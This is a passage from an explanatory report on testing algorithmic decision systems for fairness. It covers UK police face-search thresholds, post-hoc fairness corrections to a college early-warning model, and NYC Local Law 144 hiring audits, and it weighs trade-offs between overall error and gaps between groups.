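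The test supports the claim that false matches happened "far more often", but "a hundred times more often" is fragile because the exact ratios are uncertain. With 168 white volunteers and about ten searches each, the 0.04 per cent rate probably represents a single false match. The 9.9 per cent rate for Black women is based on 60 women and has a standard error of 2.6 points.

These rates are for the person in the search picture, but a false positive harms somebody already in the database who looks similar, usually a member of the same group. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would appear as the top wrong match if the search pictures had the same demographic mix as recent arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would be 27 per cent of the wrong matches, compared with 7 per cent of those arrested. Black women would be 9 per cent, compared with 1 per cent of arrests, and white men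 29 per cent, compared with 69 per cent.

Real searches could go better or worse than the test. The laboratory's database contained equal numbers of people from each group, unlike the real one, and its pictures were much clearer than most doorbell footage. The real database is also about a hundred times larger, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. The laboratory measured the gaps but did not investigate what in the software caused them.

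#### How the police chose the threshold

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women and differences between racial groups. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, told Parliament that the Home Office received the laboratory's draft findings in March 2024 (Jones, 2026, *Police*). Police chiefs learned of the results that September. Their national council raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias, then reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting too few leads.

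The share of searches with a possible match had dropped from 56 to 14 per cent, or from 14,000 to 3,500 of the 25,000 searches a month. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 loses only about 7 per cent of correct matches on the laboratory's good photographs, but it would lose more on blurred ones. To judge the complaint, one would need to know how many of the police's lost leads pointed to the right person, and the council's figures don't show that.

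At a high threshold of 0.90, the software produces no false positives but still performs unevenly. It finds 98 per cent of Asian people who are in the database, 91 per cent of white people and 87 per cent of Black people. Missing a match can leave a crime unsolved, but it does not put an innocent person under suspicion, so most people would probably accept this gap more readily than a gap in false positives.

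The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold is in use. However, the Home Office did state that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person is in the database. If that figure comes from the laboratory's results, the threshold is probably 0.80 or lower, where the racial gaps are large. In the same statement, the Home Office said only that the software is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

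#### The official response and the replacement

The Home Office relied mainly on the human reviewers. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate and bought a new algorithm, while the police reissued their training and guidance. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite regular meetings. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said that the police had adopted the technology without adequate safeguards.

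The inspectorate's report of November 2026 casts doubt on the human check. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, some did too little to confirm matches before acting on them, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to documents Wilding and Boffey obtained, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned by mistake.

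The replacement algorithm comes from the company Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025), on the laboratory's tests, reports that the algorithm can be highly accurate at settings with no significant differences between groups. The Home Office planned to try it in early 2026 and expected to bring it into service that year. It is unclear whether that has happened. In November, the inspectors were still reporting bias in the police's algorithm, and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog. Even an unbiased setting would help only if the police kept using it when it produced fewer leads.

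### Which test would have caught the fault, and when

| System | Test that would have exposed the fault | When it was possible |
|---|---|---|
| A-level grades | Deviation test of the 2019 predictions, for strong pupils at schools with weak past results | Spring 2020, before any pupil had a grade |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Process test of the model's inputs, and a review of the repayment rule | Before the model used nationality; for the rule, at the first large repayment demands |
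| Smart Check | Pattern and deviation tests, repeated on live applications | Before the pilot for the original bias; summer 2023 for the reversal |
| Police face search | Deviation test at the threshold in use, by race and sex together | 2022 at the latest |

For the A-levels, pupils with excellent earlier exam results at schools with weak A-level records are a fairer test group than pupils who beat their school's record in 2019. Ofqual could have identified the first group before the exams, and it had the data it needed for this test. The second group is selected for doing better than expected, so almost any prediction, including the model's, would have underrated it.

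In the Dutch case, a deviation test alone would have come too late and might have found nothing. An official who read the list of inputs could have objected to nationality without seeing any payment records. But removing nationality from the list would not have saved a family that lost €10,000 over a missing €500. Somebody had to question the principle itself to prevent that. An auditor is supposed to settle the principle first, but it is also the hardest thing to question once a court has approved it.

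Amsterdam ran its tests at the right times, and the live pilot revealed problems that the earlier checks could not. Some applicants still went through needless investigations, but the harm was limited because the pilot was short and a flag did not cut off anyone's income.

The police also had the right test, and its result led them to adopt a safer threshold. They dropped it after about a month, even though they had the evidence for it. Twenty-one months passed between the draft findings and their publication, during which people in the custody database had no way of knowing that a stranger's face was more likely to be mistaken for theirs if they were Black or Asian.

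## What to do when the tests disagree

When British police chiefs raised the threshold for face searches, wrong matches became rarer and more evenly spread, but officers got far fewer leads. The software could not give them both, so they had to decide which mattered more. An office that runs a pattern test and a deviation test can get four combinations of results:

| Pattern test | Deviation test | Example | What there is reason to do |
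|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | An office that wrongly refuses 3 per cent of each group | Keep the system, check its process and repeat the tests on new cases |
| Pass | Fail | The teacher who marks down a small group | Find the cause and correct the affected cases |
| Fail | Pass | The bank clerk who tosses a coin | Improve the decisions for everybody |
| Fail | Fail | Amsterdam's original fraud model | Limit the harm at once, then repair the system or withdraw it |

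An office with a single system can often repair it and test again. The choice is harder when the office has several candidate systems and none passes both tests.

### Three programs and three rules

Suppose an office owes the same payment to 8,000 households in group A and 2,000 in group B. It will accept a program that wrongly refuses no more than 3 per cent of all these households (the pattern test), with a gap between the groups of no more than one percentage point (the deviation test). Three programs are available:

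| Wrongful refusals | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 (1%) | 160 (2%) | 320 (4%) |
| Group B | 120 (6%) | 70 (3.5%) | 80 (4%) |
| All households | 200 (2%) | 230 (2.3%) | 400 (4%) |
| Gap between groups | 5 points | 1.5 points | 0 |

Programs 1 and 2 pass only the pattern test, and Program 3 passes only the deviation test.

One rule follows the strict priority that Rawls gave to fair opportunity. The office discards every program that fails the deviation test and chooses the best of the rest, which is Program 3. This rule is simple and leaves little room for exceptions, but the result depends heavily on how large a gap the office tolerates. If the office had accepted a gap of 1.5 points, it would have chosen Program 2 and wrongly refused 170 fewer households.

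A second rule gives each result a weight. If one point of gap counts as much as half a point of overall error, the programs score 4.5, 3.05 and 4. Program 2 wins because it has the lowest score, and it would win with any weight on the gap between about 0.09 and 1.13, so people who disagree about the weight could still agree on the program. Hertweck and colleagues suggest drawing the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. All three programs are on the front, so it doesn't rule any of them out, but it shows how much overall error each reduction in the gap would add.

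The office could also examine the errors themselves instead of applying a fixed rule. Perhaps 100 of Program 1's mistakes in group B come from one outdated address file, which staff can correct in a week. After that correction, Program 1 would wrongly refuse 1 per cent of each group and do better than both other programs. But managers who may consider any factor can find a reason to choose the program they already wanted, so they should at least write down their reasons before they learn which program is cheapest.

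Program 3 has no gap, but both groups do worse under it than under Program 2. It is on the Pareto front only because one of the two measures is the gap. If the office instead used each group's error rate as a measure, Program 3 would no longer be on the front. Rawls's priority rule would not require Program 3 either, because he allowed an inequality of opportunity that improves the opportunities of those who have less. Under Program 2, group B has a higher risk than group A but a lower risk than it would have under Program 3.

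### Levelling down

Choosing Program 3 over Program 2 would be levelling down, the old objection to equality. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that common methods for making algorithms fairer do this routinely. Its example is a program that predicts lung cancer and underestimates the risk for Black patients. To use invented numbers, the program might identify 90 of every 100 white patients who will develop cancer and 70 of every 100 such Black patients. The hospital can lower the cut-off for Black patients until the program finds 80, though this would lead to some unnecessary scans. If lowering it further would cause too many false alarms, the hospital could still close the gap by relabelling some white patients as low risk, so that the program misses ten more of their cancers, but this would not help any Black patient.

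Requiring equal results for two groups doesn't set the level of those results. A program that identifies nobody's cancer treats both groups equally, and so does one that flags everyone. Engineers usually pick the most accurate of the equal options. They lose the least accuracy by changing the predictions the program is least sure of in both groups, which raises one group's results and lowers the other's.

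Mittelstadt and colleagues checked this by running the beginners' examples for two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, after making the Fairlearn models slightly more complex. In both, the gap closed partly because the better-off group did worse. This was hard to notice because the usual reports give the difference between the groups but not each group's result. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on image recognition, where most fairness methods narrowed the gap by finding fewer true cases in every group.

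The objection applies only if one group's loss doesn't benefit the other. If the hospital had a fixed number of scans, each one it withheld from a white patient could go to a Black patient, and the question would be who needed it more. The same is true of exam grades when applicants compete for university places. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this limit. They also don't object to measuring gaps to find out whether something is wrong, only to using the gap to decide which program to deploy.

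Their alternative is to require a minimum level for every group. An authority might insist that a screening program find at least 85 per cent of cancers in each group, and then choose the most accurate program that does. In the three-program example, requiring that at least 95 per cent of eligible households in each group be paid would exclude Program 1, which pays only 94 per cent of eligible households in group B. The authority would then choose Program 2 because it makes fewer mistakes than Program 3.

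Choosing between equality and a minimum also means deciding which spreads of deviations are unfair. Suppose a system gives everyone in one group what they need, but only 90 per cent of people in another. If harmful deviations should fall equally on both groups, this is a sign of structural injustice in the narrow sense. If each group only needs protection from too much harm, and 90 per cent is enough, there is nothing to correct. Hertweck and colleagues think reasonable people can disagree about which standard is right. One could also apply maximin to the groups' error rates, making the highest rate as low as possible, which again selects Program 2.

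A minimum avoids pointless harm, but it can allow a large gap between groups. The benefits office at the start of this report would have passed a minimum of 95 per cent, because it paid almost 96 per cent of eligible minority households correctly, yet it exposed those households to sixteen times the majority's risk. An office could avoid both problems by setting a minimum, continuing to report the gap, and rejecting any change that closes it by making one group worse off without helping anyone.

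### What corrections did to students

Many organisations buy their program from a company and may not alter it, so they can't choose between programs and can only adjust the outputs afterwards. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, September 2026) tested six such corrections on an early-warning system, which colleges use to identify students unlikely to finish so that advisers can contact them.

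They had records of 168,550 students starting their first semester at a public college in Ontario. Since they could not experiment on the college's commercial system, they built a similar model and treated it as sealed. They set up the corrections on one part of the data and tested them on 42,138 other students. A struggling student whom the model misses gets no call from an adviser. A successful student whom it flags takes up an adviser's time and may feel singled out. The paper counts a prediction of success as the "positive" result, so the figures below translate its error rates into these two mistakes. Here they are for domestic and international students:

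| Correction | Struggling students missed: domestic | International | Successful students flagged: domestic | International |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 56.3% | 7.9% | 1.9% |
| Tune one cut-off for everyone | 49.9% | 56.4% | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| Adjust the scores separately for each group | 43.8% | 56.3% | 7.9% | 1.9% |
| Change uncertain predictions according to group | 38.4% | 58.2% | 11.7% | 1.7% |
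| Reverse predictions with high "bias scores" | 43.8% | 55.1% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| Replace some predictions with a second model's | 43.8% | 77.3% | 7.9% | 1.0% |
| Predict success for about half of each group | 16.4% | 8.7% | 37.1% | 50.0% |

The separate adjustment changed no predictions. Two of the others did the opposite of what their designers presumably wanted. Both treat the smallest group as the disadvantaged one and predict success for its members more often in order to help them. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92 per cent of them, compared with 76 per cent of domestic students. Substituting the second model's predictions changed 706 results, all for international students, and raised the share of struggling international students who would get no call from 56 to 77 per cent.

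McConvey and colleagues describe this as favouring a group that was already ahead. That is true if a prediction of success is a benefit, but a struggling student needs to be flagged. Struggling international students were less likely to be flagged than struggling domestic students before the correction, and the gap was much wider after it. When the team reran both methods, set to favour whichever group had the lower rate of predicted success, one narrowed the gap in predictions by about half but missed more struggling domestic students, and the other changed nothing.

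Predicting success for only half of each group caught most of the students in trouble, but it also flagged more than half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 urgent cases. If a flag led only to a friendly email, this might be a good trade-off.

The results for gender explain the paper's title. Before any correction, the model needlessly flagged 3.4 per cent of successful women and 6.9 per cent of successful men. Reversing the predictions with high bias scores brought both figures below 1 per cent. But the share of struggling students the model missed rose from 56 to 84 per cent among women and from 41 to 73 per cent among men. McConvey and colleagues call this kind of correction "fairness theatre", because it improves the published measure while the burdens on students persist or grow. They don't suggest that anyone intends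 to deceive.

None of the methods clearly helped students whose gender the college had either recorded as neither male nor female or not recorded at all. The test data contained only 42 of these students. The published rates imply that 18 of them succeeded and that the uncorrected model needlessly flagged six, which is too few to say much about the size of the problem.

These exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. They come from one college and a stand-in model, the team had to adapt some of the methods to work without access to the model, and the college's definition of failure includes students who transferred or ran out of money. The reversals in Amsterdam after the city reweighted its fraud model suggest that the broader problem does carry over, although that correction changed how the model was trained. Before adopting any correction, an office should compare both kinds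 of error in every group, with and without it, and count how many decisions it changes.

McConvey and colleagues would rather give colleges more power over the product. A contract could give the college the right to have the model retrained, require regular audits that student representatives can read, and set penalties if disparities exceed an agreed limit. They also point to research suggesting that, where help is scarce, hiring more advisers can do more good than improving predictions.

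### What legal audits measure

A company can commission an audit, publish it and obey the law without running either of the two tests. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to hire or promote people. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires auditors to calculate the selection rate for each sex and for each race or ethnicity, then divide each rate by the highest one to get an impact ratio. For tools that only give scores, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top 5 per cent.

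The law does not require error rates. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and that 50 of each are qualified. A program selects 40 men, of whom 38 are qualified, and 40 women, of whom 20 are qualified. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, but the program has selected 76 per cent of the qualified men and 40 per cent of the qualified women. A low ratio can also wrongly suggest unfairness if one group contains more qualified applicants.

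Local Law 144 doesn't set a pass mark either. The usual benchmark is 0.8, from the federal four-fifths guideline, which is not the legal standard for discrimination.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the audits. The students found 18. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

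The published audits looked reassuring. Wright and colleagues report that 96 per cent of them had ratios above 0.8, and Galdón-Clavell repeats the figure as the share with "passing" ratios. But it can't be a share of audits, because there were only 13 different reports and no whole number of them makes 96 per cent. Wright and colleagues also counted 386 individual ratios, of which nine were below 0.8, so nearly 98 per cent met the benchmark. With about thirty ratios in each report, many audits could contain a low one even if nearly all ratios were high. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of them.

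Missing data make even the good ratios doubtful. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and half of the group selected most often, which gives a ratio of 0.8. Another 50 applicants are of unknown background. If all 50 belonged to the first group, its selection rate could be anything from 40 of 150 to 90 of 150, so its ratio could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8 on this extreme assumption, and 28 per cent if the unknown applicants resembled the known ones. Some auditors had used randomly generated scores.

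Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results, since a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone sue them. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective".

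Federal pressure has weakened too. In April 2025, an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that have unequal effects but no discriminatory intent. Job applicants can still bring such cases themselves under the Civil Rights Act, which the order did not repeal.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems used in employment as high-risk and requires risk management, human oversight and monitoring once a system is in use. An agreement of May 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. They could lead a company to examine its errors and their causes, which a table of selection rates cannot show. But Galdón-Clavell notes that EU law, though it prohibits indirect discrimination, has no numerical equivalent of the four-fifths guideline. Without a required measure, a company has more freedom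 to choose one that makes its system look good.

### Remedies other than a better program

An office may do more good by changing what happens after an error. The easiest change is often to reduce the harm an error does, for instance by paying suspected households until staff have checked their claims. This helps every wrongly flagged household, whatever its group, and nobody has to agree on a fairness measure first.

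Review and redress need more care. Suppose the office in Program 1 either reviews every refusal itself or waits for people to appeal. Its reviewers reverse 80 per cent of the mistakes in each group. Appeals always succeed when the office was wrong, but 80 per cent of wrongly refused households appeal in group A and only 40 per cent in group B, where fewer people know how.

| Wrongful refusals that remain | Group A | Group B | Risk in B compared with A |
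|---|---|---|---|
| No review or appeal | 80 (1%) | 120 (6%) | 6 times |
| Office reviews every refusal | 16 (0.2%) | 24 (1.2%) | 6 times |
| Households must appeal | 16 (0.2%) | 72 (3.6%) | 18 times |

Automatic review shrinks the gap from five points to one but leaves the relative risk unchanged. The appeal system also helps both groups, but it triples the relative risk. An auditor who tested only the program's first decisions would miss this, so she should repeat the deviation test on the results after appeals.

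A lottery suits scarce goods when the evidence can't separate the candidates. If a training course has 100 places, the office might give 60 to the applicants whose need is clearly greatest and draw lots for the other 40 among 80 people whose scores are too close to call. Each of the 80 then has the same 50% chance, which is easier to defend than a correction that treats two people with the same score differently because of their group. But a lottery doesn't help someone whose mistakenly low score keeps her out of the draw. It also makes no sense for benefits that the law grants to everyone who qualifies, because a draw would only create new mistakes.

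The remaining option is to stop using the system, and an office has good reason to do so if the system harms people in ways that nobody can undo and the office can't reduce the errors quickly, or if the process test shows something like the Dutch tax service's use of nationality. The case is less clear when the system is merely unequal, because the caseworkers who take over may be worse. To find out, the office has to measure their errors before it installs the system, or keep giving them a random share of cases while the system runs.
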